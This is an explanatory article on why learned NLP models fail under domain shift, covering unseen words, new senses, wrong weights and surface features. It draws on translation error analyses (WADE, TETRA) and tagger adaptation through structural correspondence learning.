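# How learned models fail in new domains: unseen words, new meanings, wrong weights and misleading surface features

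## Domains, features and weights

Machine learning fits a program to examples instead of relying on rules written by hand. A developer collects inputs with their correct outputs, such as product reviews labeled as praise or complaint, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs mostly match the labels. The developer then tests the model on examples not used in training. If those examples come from the same collection, the result is a fair estimate of how well the model will do on similar text, but it may be far too high for other kinds of text.

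Models are often used on a different kind of text from the kind they learned from. Daumé and Marcu (2006), in *Domain Adaptation for Statistical Classifiers*, noted that researchers had spent millions of dollars annotating text for grammar and meaning, and that most of it was news, chiefly from the Wall Street Journal. Meanwhile, interest was growing in programs for biomedical articles, e-mail and transcripts of meetings. Translation systems learned mostly from transcripts of political meetings, but their users often wanted to translate news. Daumé's lecture slides, *Understanding and adapting statistical models* (2014), illustrate the gap with two sentences. One, from the Journal, reports in full grammatical English that Pierre Vinken will join a board as a nonexecutive director. The other, from a hospital record, contains "LV systolic fn normal with EF 60%", which omits "is" and "of" and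 abbreviates "left ventricle", "function" and "ejection fraction".

### What counts as a domain

Researchers call each of these bodies of text a domain, but they have never agreed on what the word covers. Plank (2016), in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, calls it an overloaded term. It usually means topic or genre, but collections of text also differ in author, purpose, medium and sentence type. The survey *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) describes a domain by its provenance (where the text came from), topic (which shows mainly in the vocabulary) and genre (function, register, syntax and style). Irvine, Morgan and colleagues, in *Measuring Machine Translation Errors in New Domains* (2013), use "domain" for subject, genre and register together, and admit that this is imprecise.

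A domain is, loosely, a body of data with its own topic, style and origin, such as parliamentary debates or drug leaflets. Domains defined this loosely can differ in several ways at once. Debates and leaflets differ in vocabulary, sentence structure and intended reader, so when a model is less accurate on one than on the other, the drop in accuracy alone does not show which difference caused it.

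The source domain is the domain a model learns from, and the target domain is the one its users apply it to. Irvine and colleagues call them "old" and "new" because in translation "source" and "target" already refer to the two languages. Domain shift is any difference between the two domains in the inputs, the outputs or the relation between inputs and outputs.

### From features to an answer

A feature is a property of the input that a model can use. For text, the simplest kind is the presence of a word: x(i) is 1 if the review contains word number i, and 0 if it does not. A weight is the number by which a feature raises or lowers the score of an output. If w(y, i) is the weight that connects feature i to output y, the score of y for the input x is

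score(x, y) = Σᵢ w(y, i) · x(i)

and the model returns the output with the highest score. This is a linear scorer. The classifier of Daumé and Marcu has this form, with one extra step that turns scores into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total over all outputs. That step leaves the order of the outputs as it was.

Their example is a part-of-speech tagger, a program that labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. In the Wall Street Journal, "monitor" is almost always a verb, so a tagger trained on the Journal learns a large weight from "monitor" to "verb". In technical documentation the word is most likely a noun, so that weight pushes the tagger toward the wrong label. "The" is a determiner in both domains, so its weight remains useful.

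Where the weights come from explains a good deal of what goes wrong later. Training looks for the weights that make the correct training labels as probable as possible, minus a penalty that grows with the square of each weight. Differentiating that quantity with respect to a single weight w(y, i) gives

Σₙ xₙ(i) · (1[yₙ = y] − p(y | xₙ)) − w(y, i)/σ²

where n runs over the training examples, 1[yₙ = y] is 1 if example n has the label y and 0 otherwise, and σ² sets the strength of the penalty. Training stops where this expression is zero. Suppose first that word i never occurred in training. Then every xₙ(i) is 0, the sum vanishes, and the only solution is a weight of exactly zero. If the word did occur, its weight rises for as long as the word accompanies y more often than the model predicts. Nothing in the expression depends on why the word accompanies y. A word that expresses praise and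 a word that merely tends to turn up in reviews by satisfied people acquire their weights by the same rule.

Neural networks are not linear, but their last step is. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, explains the need for the earlier steps with pictures of cats and dogs. The brightness of one pixel is no evidence for either animal, because what a pixel contributes depends on the pixels around it, and nobody knows how to write down the right combinations by hand. So the network learns them. Each hidden layer computes weighted sums of the layer below and passes them through a nonlinear function, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. (Without that function a stack of layers would collapse into a single linear one.) For a network with one hidden layer,

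h = σ(W₁x + b₁), o = W₂h + b₂

where σ is now the nonlinear function, h holds the learned features and o the scores. The textbook describes all the layers before the last as the representation and the last as a linear predictor on top of it. In a network, then, a feature is typically a direction in an internal representation instead of a word, and W₂ holds the weights.

Learned features add another way for a model to fail. In a model built on a word list, the features are dependable because a word like "excellent" is either in the review or not. A learned feature may respond differently to a cartoon than it did to photographs, and then the scores are wrong even if every weight in W₂ is still appropriate.

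### Three kinds of shift

Statisticians classify domain shift by which part of the data's distribution changes. Let p(x, y) be the probability of meeting input x together with output y. It factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) · p(x) = p(x | y) · p(y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) studies programs that estimate what a student has learned. It derives three kinds of shift from this identity, and the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the same three. Below, the subscript S marks the source domain and T the target.

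In covariate shift, only the distribution of inputs changes, so p_S(x) ≠ p_T(x) but p(y | x) stays the same. ("Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable.) *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a classifier that learns from photographs of cats and dogs and then has to classify cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, although it looks different from a photographed one.

Label shift is a change in how often each output occurs, so p_S(y) ≠ p_T(y), while p(x | y) stays the same. Flu causes the same symptoms in January as in July, but many more patients have it in January. A fever is therefore more likely to be flu in January, which means that p(y | x) changes too. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) makes this explicit in its comparison of the shifts.

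Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and outputs, p_S(y | x) ≠ p_T(y | x). For example, Americans in different regions have different names for soft drinks, so the best translation of a foreign word for them depends on where the reader lives. Michel's thesis *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) requires p(x) to stay fixed under concept shift, whereas *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* also allows it to change. The broader definition suits language better because a new domain almost always changes the inputs.

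*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) argues that p(y | x) should be treated as a probability rather than a fixed answer, because real data contain noisy labels and hidden factors that affect both input and output. In Michel's example from abusive language detection, "queer" is an insult from some speakers, while others have reclaimed the word for themselves. If the input does not include who is speaking, even human annotators can find it hard to tell whether a sentence is abusive. Two websites with different users could then have different values of p(abusive | "queer") without any change in the language.

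The three shifts differ a lot in how far a developer can correct for them. Under covariate shift, the developer can multiply each training example's share of the error by p_T(x)/p_S(x), so that inputs that are rare in the source and common in the target gain influence. This takes only unlabelled text from the target domain. It fails where p_S(x) = 0, as with a word that never occurred in training, because the ratio is infinite and there is no training example to apply it to. A similar correction for label shift uses p_T(y)/p_S(y). Concept shift has no general correction. If everyone began to call cats "dogs" and dogs "cats", the pictures would stay the same, so unlabelled pictures would not reveal the change. The developer needs new labels, or some reason to believe that the change is small or gradual.

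### A classifier for book reviews

The following example is invented. A developer trains a sentiment classifier, a program that sorts reviews into praise and complaint, on reviews of books. With only two outputs, all that matters is the difference between a word's weight for praise and its weight for complaint, so one number per word will do. A total above zero means praise and a total below zero means complaint. Training produces these weights, and every other word has a weight of zero:

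- excellent: +2.0
- waste: −2.0
- predictable: −1.5
- Christmas: +0.8

"Predictable" is negative because readers complain about predictable plots. "Christmas" is positive because many of the books in the collection were presents, and the recipients mostly liked them.

On books the classifier does well. "Christmas present, a waste of paper" scores 0.8 − 2.0 = −1.2, correctly a complaint. The developer now applies it to reviews of kitchen equipment. (*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) uses the same move, from books to kitchen products, to illustrate a natural change of topic.)

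| Kitchen review | Score | Classifier's answer | What the reviewer meant | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a breeze to clean" | 0 | none | praise | unseen word |
| "predictable results every time" | −1.5 | complaint | praise | wrong weight |
| "Christmas present, lid cracked" | +0.8 | praise | complaint | surface feature |

"Breeze" and "clean" never occurred in the book reviews, so their weights are zero. "A" and "to" are as common in praise as in complaint, so their weights are zero too. The total score is therefore zero, and if the developer requires an answer, it depends on how the program breaks ties.

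"Predictable" occurred often in the book reviews, and its weight of −1.5 was right for novels, but that weight has the wrong sign for kitchen products. More book reviews would not help, since they would only confirm that weight. A similar problem arises with real reviews. *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders* (Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira, 2007) starts from the observation that people express sentiment differently about different products.

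Like the weight on "predictable", the weight on "Christmas" suited books and does not suit saucepans, but it arose differently. "Predictable" is part of the reviewer's judgement in both domains, whereas removing "Christmas" from a review would leave the verdict unchanged. "Christmas" went with praise in the training data only because of who had bought those books and why. Such a feature is called a surface feature (many researchers say "spurious feature" or "shortcut"). It could mislead the classifier on book reviews too, for example if a review of an unwanted Christmas present had no other words with nonzero weight. The boundary is not sharp, and it is debatable which side many real features fall on.

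A single mistake can have two causes. In the Christmas review, "cracked" also has no weight. If its weight had been −1.5, the total would have been −0.7 and the answer correct. The surface feature decides the outcome because the words that should have outweighed it are missing from the model.

These failures do not correspond neatly to the three kinds of shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, counts unfamiliar vocabulary as covariate shift and a negative word that becomes positive slang as concept shift, which works if x is a word. But if x is the entire review, "predictable results every time" is praise for a kitchen timer on any website, so p(y | x) is the same in both domains and only the inputs have shifted. If x is only what the classifier retains, namely that the word "predictable" is present, the probability of a complaint given x has fallen, which is concept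 shift. The names of the shifts describe data and depend on how much of the data counts as the input. To explain a particular wrong answer, it is more useful to ask what was missing or mistaken in the model than to name the shift.

### Many possible outputs

The table omits one more cause of failure because a two-way classifier cannot show it. A sentiment classifier gives every word a weight towards praise or complaint, and both answers are always available. If "predictable" acquires a favourable meaning, the fix is to change its weight.

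An older type of translation system stores, for each foreign phrase, a list of the translations that occurred in its training data. Daumé's slides show a small example from a French-to-English system trained on text from the Canadian parliament. For the French word "mode", the list contains "fashion", with a score of 0.35. For "administration", it contains "directors" at 0.23 and "administration" at 0.08. In a drug leaflet, the correct translations are "method" and "administration", and the system gets both wrong. Raising the score of "administration" would fix that error, but no change to the scores can produce "method", because it is not on the list.

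Irvine and colleagues sort translation errors into four kinds and call the missing "method" an error of sense. They define a sense as a particular translation, so a new sense is a known word's translation that never occurred in training. It differs from a wrong weight only when there are many possible outputs, so that the right one can be absent for a given word.

Irvine and colleagues' counts on that translation system come first because they cover unseen words, new senses and wrong scores together in the output of one program. Unseen words come next, first in models that use whole words as their units and then in models that split words into pieces. The remaining topics are known words with new meanings, known features with the wrong weights, and surface features, which can go unnoticed as long as the test data come from the same place as the training data.

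## Four sources of error, counted in a translation system

To find out which causes matter in practice, Irvine and colleagues tested a French-to-English translation system outside its training domain and looked for the cause of each wrong word. They trained it on 8.1 million sentence pairs from the Canadian House of Commons and its committees, covering 2001 to 2009, then used it to translate news commentary, European Medicines Agency leaflets, scientific abstracts and film subtitles.

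The system was phrase-based, an older design that neural networks have since replaced. It used a phrase table, which is a scored list of translations for each phrase. To build the table, a program first aligned the training sentences by estimating which English word translated which French word. The table from the parliamentary debates had 479 million entries. To translate a new sentence, the system cut the French into phrases, looked each one up and searched for the combination of translations with the highest total score. Part of that score came from a language model, which rated how plausible the English was regardless of the French. There were too many combinations to try them all, so the search kept a limited number of promising partial translations at each step and dropped the rest. This method is called beam search, and the number kept is the beam width.

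### One phrase, three different mistakes

The earlier examples "mode" and "administration" come from a single heading in the drug leaflets, "mode et voie(s) d'administration", which means "method and route(s) of administration". The system's translation was "fashion and voie(s) of directors". Three words are wrong, each for a different reason, and Irvine and colleagues add a fourth reason that this example does not show:

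- SEEN: the French word never occurred in training. The debates almost certainly contained "voie", but to this program "voie(s)" is a different word. With no entry to look up, it copied the French into the English.
- SENSE: the French word occurred in training, but never with the translation it needs here, as with "mode" and "method".
- SCORE: the right translation was available and another one scored higher, as "directors" did for "administration".
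- SEARCH: the right translation would have had the highest total, but beam search dropped it too early.

Every wrong choice of word belongs to exactly one of these four classes. Mistakes in word order fall outside them.

SEARCH errors were negligible. Irvine and colleagues tested this by widening the beam and measuring BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap between a machine translation and a human one. Widening the beam from 10 to 200 added about one point in every domain, and widths of 500 and 1,000 added nothing more. They used 200 after that and counted any remaining SEARCH errors as SCORE errors.

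### Sorting the errors word by word

Their first method, Word Alignment Driven Evaluation (WADE), needs a human translation of each test sentence, called the reference. A program aligns the French words with the words of the reference. The translation system also keeps a record of which English words it produced for which French ones. For each French word and each reference word aligned with it, WADE goes through the following steps:

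1. If the system produced the reference word for that French word, the pair is correct.
2. If it did not, and the French word is missing from the phrase table, the pair is a SEEN error.
3. If the French word is in the table but never with that reference word, it is a SENSE error.
4. In all other cases it is a SCORE error.

A system can still translate an unseen word correctly by copying it, because many names are the same in both languages. WADE counts these cases as "freebies". They made up 4.5% of all pairs in the drug leaflets, and the table below includes them under "correct".

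| Text translated | Correct (%) | SEEN (%) | SENSE (%) | SCORE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 57.42 | 5.73 | 11.02 | 25.84 |
| Drug leaflets | 55.97 | 9.28 | 16.16 | 18.59 |
| Science abstracts | 56.20 | 10.22 | 13.58 | 20.00 |
| Subtitles | 55.76 | 5.25 | 13.93 | 25.06 |

On parliamentary debates, its own domain, the same system got 67.64% of the pairs right. This score understates the quality of its translations because WADE accepts only the exact word in the reference, and counts a good synonym or a different ending on the right word as an error. The 44% of pairs marked wrong in the drug leaflets therefore include many acceptable translations. The fall of almost twelve points from the debates to the leaflets is a better guide to the effect of changing domain than either percentage alone.

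Nouns accounted for more errors than any other part of speech, in every domain and every class. In the science abstracts, "mesures" often meant "measurements", but the system translated it as "savings", "actions", "issues" and "provisions", its usual meanings in parliamentary text. This is a SCORE error because "measurements" was in the table. "Finis" should have been translated as "finite", but that was not in the table, so the system wrote "finish" or "finished".

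### Repairing one cause at a time

WADE counts a wrong article and a wrong drug name as one error each. To measure how much each cause affects the whole translation, Irvine and colleagues used a second method, Table Enhancement for Translation Analysis (TETRA). They started with a mixed system, whose phrase table is a weighted average of the parliamentary table and one built from target-domain text. They then copied selected parts of the mixed table into the parliamentary system and measured BLEU again.

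To repair only the SEEN errors, it adds the entries whose French side contains a word that never occurred in the debates. For SENSE errors, it adds new English translations of French phrases that were already in the table. To test for SCORE errors, it adds no entries. It keeps only the entries that the parliamentary and mixed tables share, and compares BLEU with the old and new scores.

| Text translated | Parliamentary system | Missing words added | Missing senses added | Shared entries, old scores | Shared entries, new scores | Mixed system |
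|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug leaflets | 28.69 | 31.02 | 30.59 | 28.89 | 30.21 | 36.60 |
| Science abstracts | 26.13 | 27.72 | 27.29 | 26.09 | 28.68 | 32.23 |
| Subtitles | 15.10 | 15.96 | 16.41 | 14.99 | 16.25 | 18.49 |

For the leaflets and the abstracts, each addition enlarged the phrase table by well under 1%. Even so, adding the missing words alone raised the BLEU score on the leaflets by 2.33 points.

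But the mixed system gained 7.91 points on the leaflets, and no single repair gained even a third of that. Adding the missing senses gained 1.90 points and the new scores 1.32. All three repairs together total 5.55, which leaves more than two points unexplained. BLEU gains need not add up, so part of the gap may not reflect a separate source of error. Part may also come from French phrases that no repair covers, those made up entirely of familiar words that never occurred together in the parliamentary text. Drug leaflets are full of set phrases, so such entries could matter a good deal there, but none of the TETRA experiments adds them separately. In the subtitles, the three repairs add up to almost exactly the mixed system's gain.

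Adding new-domain data seems to have helped much less with news than with the other three domains. The 2013 paper gives the parliamentary system's score on news as 22.81 BLEU, but *Domain Adaptation in Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Daumé and colleagues, 2012), the report of the workshop where the study began, gives 23.82. The higher number is more plausible, since the parliamentary system still scored 23.72 when it had only the shared entries. If it is right, adding all the news data raised the score by only a third of a point, to 24.15. The share of pairs that WADE counted as correct also rose only slightly, from 57.42% to 57.77%. The news collection was small, but the science collection was about the same size and helped a great deal, so news commentary is evidently close to parliamentary debate. Irvine and colleagues point out that most earlier research on adapting translation systems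 had used news as its new domain, and so had studied an unusually easy case.

Some of the apparent shift in news was only a difference in spelling. Making American, British and Canadian spellings uniform reduced the effect of unseen words in news by more than half.

### What new data does to an old error

Irvine and colleagues also compared how each word pair was classified under the parliamentary system and the mixed one. The table below shows the results for the drug leaflets, as percentages of all pairs. Each row is a class under the parliamentary system, and each column is a class under the mixed system, which had leaflet data as well.

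| Before | Correct after | SEEN after | SENSE after | SCORE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (56.0) | 52.7 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 |
| SEEN (9.3) | 2.3 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| SENSE (16.2) | 2.3 | 0 | 11.3 | 2.6 |
| SCORE (18.6) | 5.3 | 0 | 0 | 13.3 |

Of the 9.3 points of SEEN errors, 2.3 became correct and 2.5 became SENSE errors, where the new training data contained the word but not the translation that the test sentence needed. Adding examples of a missing word therefore may not fix the error, because the examples also have to cover the word's different translations.

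Most SENSE errors did not change, and 11.3 of the original 16.2 points were still SENSE errors afterwards. The paper's text says that half became correct and half became SCORE errors, but this is roughly true only of the ones that changed. Even when the missing translation was added, it had to compete with the old ones. "Method" can now be in the table as a translation of "mode" and still score lower than "fashion", which the eight million parliamentary sentences favor.

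Many SENSE errors remained even after the addition of 472,000 sentence pairs from drug leaflets, probably in part because such errors would occur in any domain. A sense here is simply a translation, so an unusual wording by the human translator counts as a new sense, as does an unfamiliar ending on a familiar word.

### The largest class and the blame

Irvine and colleagues conclude that SEEN and SENSE errors cause most of the loss from changing domain, even though SCORE errors are the largest class in all four domains. SCORE errors are also the largest class when the system translates parliamentary debates. Choosing among several possible translations is hard in any text, so the number of SCORE errors does not show how many of them the new domain caused.

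Carpuat and colleagues compared the parliamentary system with two systems that had target-domain data, one trained only on leaflets and one trained on both collections. The parliamentary system made more SEEN errors and more SENSE errors than either, but only slightly more SCORE errors. In the later figures, adding leaflet data reduced SEEN errors from 9.28% to 4.01% and SENSE errors from 16.16% to 13.76%, while SCORE errors rose from 18.59% to 19.63%.

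SCORE errors rose even though the leaflet data corrected 5.3 points of them, more than it corrected in the other two classes combined. The corrections were outweighed by 3.2 points of previously correct pairs that became SCORE errors and another 3.1 points that had been SEEN or SENSE errors. Subtracting the newly broken pairs from the newly corrected ones leaves a gain of 2.1 points from better scores and 2.3 each from words and senses, so by this measure the three causes contributed about equally.

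The BLEU results give more support to the conclusion that missing words and senses do more harm than wrong scores. On the leaflets, adding the missing words and senses gained a total of 4.23 points, while the new scores gained only 1.32. On the science abstracts, the gains were nearly equal, at 2.75 and 2.59. The workshop report itself is ambivalent. Its section on BLEU says that the team had hoped one type of error would stand out as more severe than the others, but none did. *Domain Adaptation in Machine Translation*, a later set of slides by Carpuat with the same title as the report, says that all three categories matter, then turns to detecting new senses as the neglected problem. The case for blaming words and senses is therefore good for drug leaflets but much weaker for science.

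Another experiment suggests that reducing one type of error can increase others. Irvine and colleagues kept only the parliamentary sentences most similar to the target domain and trained a new system on those plus the target-domain data. SCORE errors fell by about two points compared with the mixed system, and by as much as four for subtitles, probably because the new system had fewer parliamentary meanings to choose from. But SEEN and SENSE errors each rose by one or two points, because the discarded sentences had also contained useful words and translations.

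### How far the numbers carry

Irvine and colleagues gave the parliamentary system a language model trained on English text from the target domain, and a few thousand translated sentences for setting the balance between its components. They did this because a language model trained only on parliamentary English would tend to reject the new words and senses that TETRA adds, making the repairs look useless. With these additions, the system scored 28.69 on drug leaflets. Carpuat and colleagues report a score of 20.90 with a parliamentary language model and no such tuning, on a slightly different test set. The difference between those scores is about as large as the difference between 28.69 and the mixed system's 36.60. The study therefore explains the loss that remains after some adaptation, and a system with no adaptation would do considerably worse.

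WADE also depends on automatic alignment, which makes mistakes. The French word "molles" is among the SENSE errors that the leaflet data corrected most often, with its correct translation listed as "capsules". But "molles" means "soft", a translation already in the parliamentary table. The alignment program had presumably matched "molles" in "capsules molles" with the wrong English word, and WADE then reported a new sense where there was none.

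To see how much this mattered, a French speaker on the team checked 1,088 leaflet sentences. She discarded 133 because the two sides did not properly translate each other, and corrected the alignments in the other 955. With her corrections, the error count fell for the parliamentary system and rose slightly for the two systems trained on leaflets, but the ranking of the three stayed the same. The check therefore supports comparisons between systems more strongly than it supports the exact size of any one error class.

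French and English are closely related, and Irvine and colleagues chose them partly because translation between them already worked well. Two studies from 2015 examined more distant languages. *Five Shades of Noise* (van der Wees, Bisazza and Monz, 2015) rebuilt WADE for Arabic-to-English and Chinese-to-English systems and applied it to text messages, chat, phone conversations, weblogs and readers' comments. Unseen words caused more errors in these texts than in news, but missing translations of known words or phrases caused considerably more errors than unseen words did.

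van der Wees, Bisazza and colleagues (2015), in *What's in a Domain?*, separated genre from topic by pairing Arabic news articles with readers' comments on the same articles. They also trained their system on equal amounts of both genres. Its phrase table contained 99.3% of the single Arabic words in the news and 97.2% of those in the comments, so hardly any words were missing. But it contained the right translation for 73.8% of the single-word pairs in the news and only 56.2% in the comments. They conclude that gaps in the table explain the difference between genres better than poor scores do. This supports Irvine and colleagues on the importance of missing senses, with the same complication that a rare wording in the reference looks like a missing sense.

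### The same division in neural systems

If anything, a change of domain hurts neural translation more. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) found that neural systems did worse than phrase-based ones outside their training domain in almost all cases. But neural systems have no phrase table, so WADE cannot analyze them without changes.

Zhang, Shapiro and colleagues (2019), in *Curriculum Learning for Domain Adaptation in Neural Machine Translation*, classified errors using the training data instead of the phrase table. A mistake on a German word is a SEEN error if the word never occurred in that data, and a SENSE error if it occurred but never aligned with the right English word. All other mistakes are SCORE errors. In German-to-English translation of TED talks, most errors were SCORE errors, and the other two types were relatively rare. They then trained a system on the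 sentences most similar to TED talks first, adding less similar ones in stages. It translated 554 more words correctly than one trained on the same sentences in random order, and nearly all of the improvement was in SCORE errors.

This looks like the opposite of the result for drug leaflets, but the two studies differ in more than the type of system. The German system was first trained on 28 million sentence pairs from subtitles, parliamentary proceedings, news and web pages, a collection that lacks few of the words in TED talks. In a phrase-based system, a SCORE error means that the right translation was in the phrase table but another scored higher. In a neural system, it means only that the right translation occurred somewhere in the training data, and the network may have learned nothing usable from it or may have lost it since. *Domain adapted machine translation* (2024) cites a finding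 by Pang and colleagues that language models fine-tuned on one domain "forget" specialised terms in favour of words from the new data. Zhang and colleagues' procedure would count a forgotten term as a SCORE error, although adjusting scores in the usual sense would not bring it back.

Hu, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation by Lexicon Induction*, came closer to a neural version of the SEEN repair. Their German-to-English system, trained on information technology text, correctly translated hardly any of the unseen words in other domains. They automatically built a bilingual word list and used it to turn English medical sentences into rough German, word by word. Further training on these artificial pairs raised BLEU on medical text from 7.43 to 20.44. This repair isolates the effect of unseen words less well than TETRA's does, because the system also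 learned from genuine medical English.

Sorting errors by these four sources requires a searchable record of the training data, which few outsiders have for a commercial large language model. Recent studies therefore sort errors by what a reader can observe. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025) collected texts that current models translate badly, and classified 47.7% of the translation errors as terminology errors and 42.3% as accuracy errors. *How Well Do Large Reasoning Models Translate?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length before answering did slightly better than others on accuracy and fluency but worse on terminology and style. A wrong technical term could be a SEEN, SENSE or SCORE error, so these results do not show which remedy would help.

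*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) suggests a partial substitute, which is to check how often each technical term occurs in large collections of text. In the study, experts judged three commercial models' translations of the Greek physician Galen. Critical errors are likely to occur in rare terms, even when the translation is fluent. The check takes little effort and doesn't need access to the training data, but it finds only rare words. It would have missed "mode", a common word that needed a different translation in a drug leaflet.

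## Words never seen in training

When a word never occurs in the training data, a linear classifier ends up with a weight of zero for it. Blitzer, Foster and Kakade (2011), in *Domain Adaptation with Coupled Subspaces*, put this in a more general form and ask when a model could handle such words correctly anyway, without any labels from the target domain. They divide every input into three parts. One part holds the features that occur in both domains, such as "excellent" in reviews of books and of kitchen equipment. Another holds those that occur only in the source, like "fascinating", and the last holds those that occur only in the target, like "a breeze". The score of a linear model is then

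score = w_both · x_both + w_source · x_source + w_target · x_target

All the training examples come from the source domain, so x_target is zero in every one of them. The squared error that training tries to reduce is therefore

Σₙ (yₙ − w_both · x_both,ₙ − w_source · x_source,ₙ)²

and w_target has dropped out of it. A weight of +5 for "a breeze" fits the book reviews exactly as well as a weight of −5. A penalty on large weights makes training choose zero, but only because zero costs least. Without a penalty the weight keeps its starting value, which in a neural network is usually a random number.

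Blitzer, Foster and Kakade define the three parts as directions in the space of inputs, not as lists of words, so their definition also covers words that occur in training but whose individual weights training doesn't determine. Suppose "Hong" and "Kong" appear in the book reviews used for training only as part of "Hong Kong". Training then determines the sum of their weights, but neither weight separately. Scoring a review of a *King Kong* DVD requires the weight of "Kong" alone.

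### What models do by default

A sentiment classifier can ignore an unknown word with little harm if the rest of the review is clear, but a part-of-speech tagger has to label every word. Schnabel (2013), in *Towards Robust Cross-Domain Domain Adaptation for Part-of-Speech Tagging*, describes the simplest policy: treat all labels as equally likely and choose between them using the neighbouring words. However, a new word is almost never a determiner, since English has few determiners and any large collection of text contains them all. The tagger can guess better by using the words that occur exactly once in the training data, because their labels resemble those of unseen words.

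Huang, Ahuja and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Representations for Weakly Supervised Natural Language Processing Tasks*, replaced every word that occurred only once in their unlabelled text, and every new word in the test data, with an "unknown" symbol. The symbol occurs in training, so the model can learn how to treat it. But "opioid" and "metastatic" become the same symbol if neither is in the vocabulary.

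Spelling can help a model tell unseen words apart. Augenstein, Derczynski and Bontcheva (2017), in *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition*, give the example of the name "Xoxarle". Like "Kenneth", it has a capital followed by six lowercase letters, and like "Simone", it ends in "e". A system trained on those two names therefore has useful weights for both features, though an initial "X" may still be new to it.

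These defaults reflect patterns in the source domain. Schnabel's tagger was trained on the Wall Street Journal, and its most frequent mistake on biomedical text was labelling ordinary nouns as proper nouns, which it did 334 times. The Journal is full of the names of companies and people, while the biomedical abstracts contain hardly any proper nouns. Some of these mistakes may only reflect different labelling rules, since annotators mostly marked "DNA" as a proper noun in the Journal and as an ordinary noun in the abstracts. Translation systems instead copy the unseen word by default, as with "voie(s)" in the drug leaflets.

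### A tagger trained on financial news

Blitzer, McDonald and Pereira (2006), in *Domain Adaptation with Structural Correspondence Learning*, measured how much unknown words cost a tagger. They trained it on 39,832 labelled sentences from the Wall Street Journal and tested it on 561 sentences from biomedical abstracts about cancer. Of roughly 13,000 words in the test, about 3,000 never occurred in the training sentences. The tagger was 87.9% accurate overall and 68.4% accurate on the unknown words, which gives:

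- errors on all words: 13,000 × 12.1% ≈ 1,570
- errors on unknown words: 3,000 × 31.6% ≈ 950
- share of errors on unknown words: 950 / 1,570 ≈ 60%

Schnabel directly counted the errors a different tagger made on another sample of the same biomedical collection. Of the 1,397 errors, 870 (62.3%) were on unknown words.

Some of those errors would have happened even if the words had been familiar. The 2006 tagger also got about 6% of the known words wrong. If it had done equally well on the unknown ones, its overall accuracy would have been just under 94%. That figure is optimistic, because the known words include many easy ones like "the" and "of". Schnabel puts the accuracy of good taggers on the Journal itself at 96% to 97%, so unknown words account for at most about two thirds of the fall from there to 87.9%.

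Another cause of errors is that some labels never appear in the training data. The biomedical annotators used two labels that are not in the Journal's scheme, one for hyphens and one for certain endings of gene names. These labels apply to 1.8% of the test words, and a tagger trained only on the Journal gets all of those words wrong.

The paper's main example is the phrase "with normal signal transduction". The tagger labelled the noun "signal" an adjective, presumably because adjectives are common between "normal" and a noun. The error shows how little a tagger trained on financial news can infer from a technical phrase, though it is not a pure example of an unseen word, because "signal" is an ordinary word that a newspaper might well use.

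### Structural correspondence learning

Blitzer, McDonald and Pereira's remedy, structural correspondence learning, uses unlabelled text from both domains. In other biomedical sentences, "signal" comes before "required", "from" and "for", where an adjective would be unusual. In the Journal, the same three words follow "investment", "buyouts" and "jail", which the labelled sentences can show to be nouns. The method finds such similarities automatically in four steps.

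1. **Choose pivot features.** A pivot feature is frequent in both domains and behaves the same way in both. Here the pivots were words that occurred more than 50 times in each domain's unlabelled text, in a particular position, such as "the next word is *required*". Frequency alone is not enough. Determiners are frequent in any English text, but a set of pivots containing nothing else would not separate nouns from adjectives.

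2. **Train a predictor for each pivot.** A linear classifier learns to predict from the other features whether the pivot is present. This needs no human labels, because the text contains the answer. The classifier for "the next word is *required*" may not use any feature derived from the next word, since that would make the task trivial. If "signal" often comes before "required", it acquires a positive weight in this classifier.

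3. **Compress the predictors.** The weights form a matrix W, with a row for each feature and a column for each pivot. A singular value decomposition factors it as W = UDVᵀ and orders the columns of U by how much of the variation in W they account for. The method keeps the first few columns and calls their transpose θ. Multiplying an input x by θ then gives a short list of numbers that summarises how its features relate to the pivots. Blitzer, McDonald and Pereira kept 25 numbers for each of 58 types of feature.

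4. **Add the new features and train the tagger.** Each word now has its original features x and the new features θx. The tagger learns weights for both from the labelled Journal sentences.

A little algebra shows how an unseen word gets a useful weight. If w holds the weights for the original features and v those for the new ones, the score of a label is

w · x + v · θx = (w + θᵀv) · x

A word i that never occurs in the Journal still has a w(i) of zero, but it also contributes (θᵀv)(i). The labelled Journal sentences determine v, and the unlabelled biomedical text determines the word's column in θ. One of the new features in the experiment separated nouns from adjectives in both domains. It grouped "receptors", "mutation" and "lesions" with "investors" and "company", and "neuronal" and "metastatic" with "political".

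| Tagger | All words (% correct) | Unknown words (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled Journal text only | 87.9 | 68.4 |
| With features learned from unlabelled biomedical text alone | 88.4 | 70.9 |
| With structural correspondence learning | 88.9 | 72.0 |

The overall gain of one point amounts to about 130 words, and some 108 of them were unknown words, which the method was meant to fix. But it still mislabelled about 840 unknown words. Labelled sentences from the target domain helped far more. A tagger trained on only 500 biomedical sentences, and nothing from the Journal, was 94.5% accurate. Adding the ordinary Journal tagger's predictions as features raised that to 95.6%, and using the improved tagger's predictions instead raised it to 96.1%.

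### When unlabelled text is enough

The 2006 paper shows that the method works to some extent, and Blitzer, Foster and Kakade tried to state the conditions under which it must work. Their method, which they call coupled, also learns from unlabelled text which features go together, but for each domain it learns a separate projection, a linear map that compresses the input to fewer directions.

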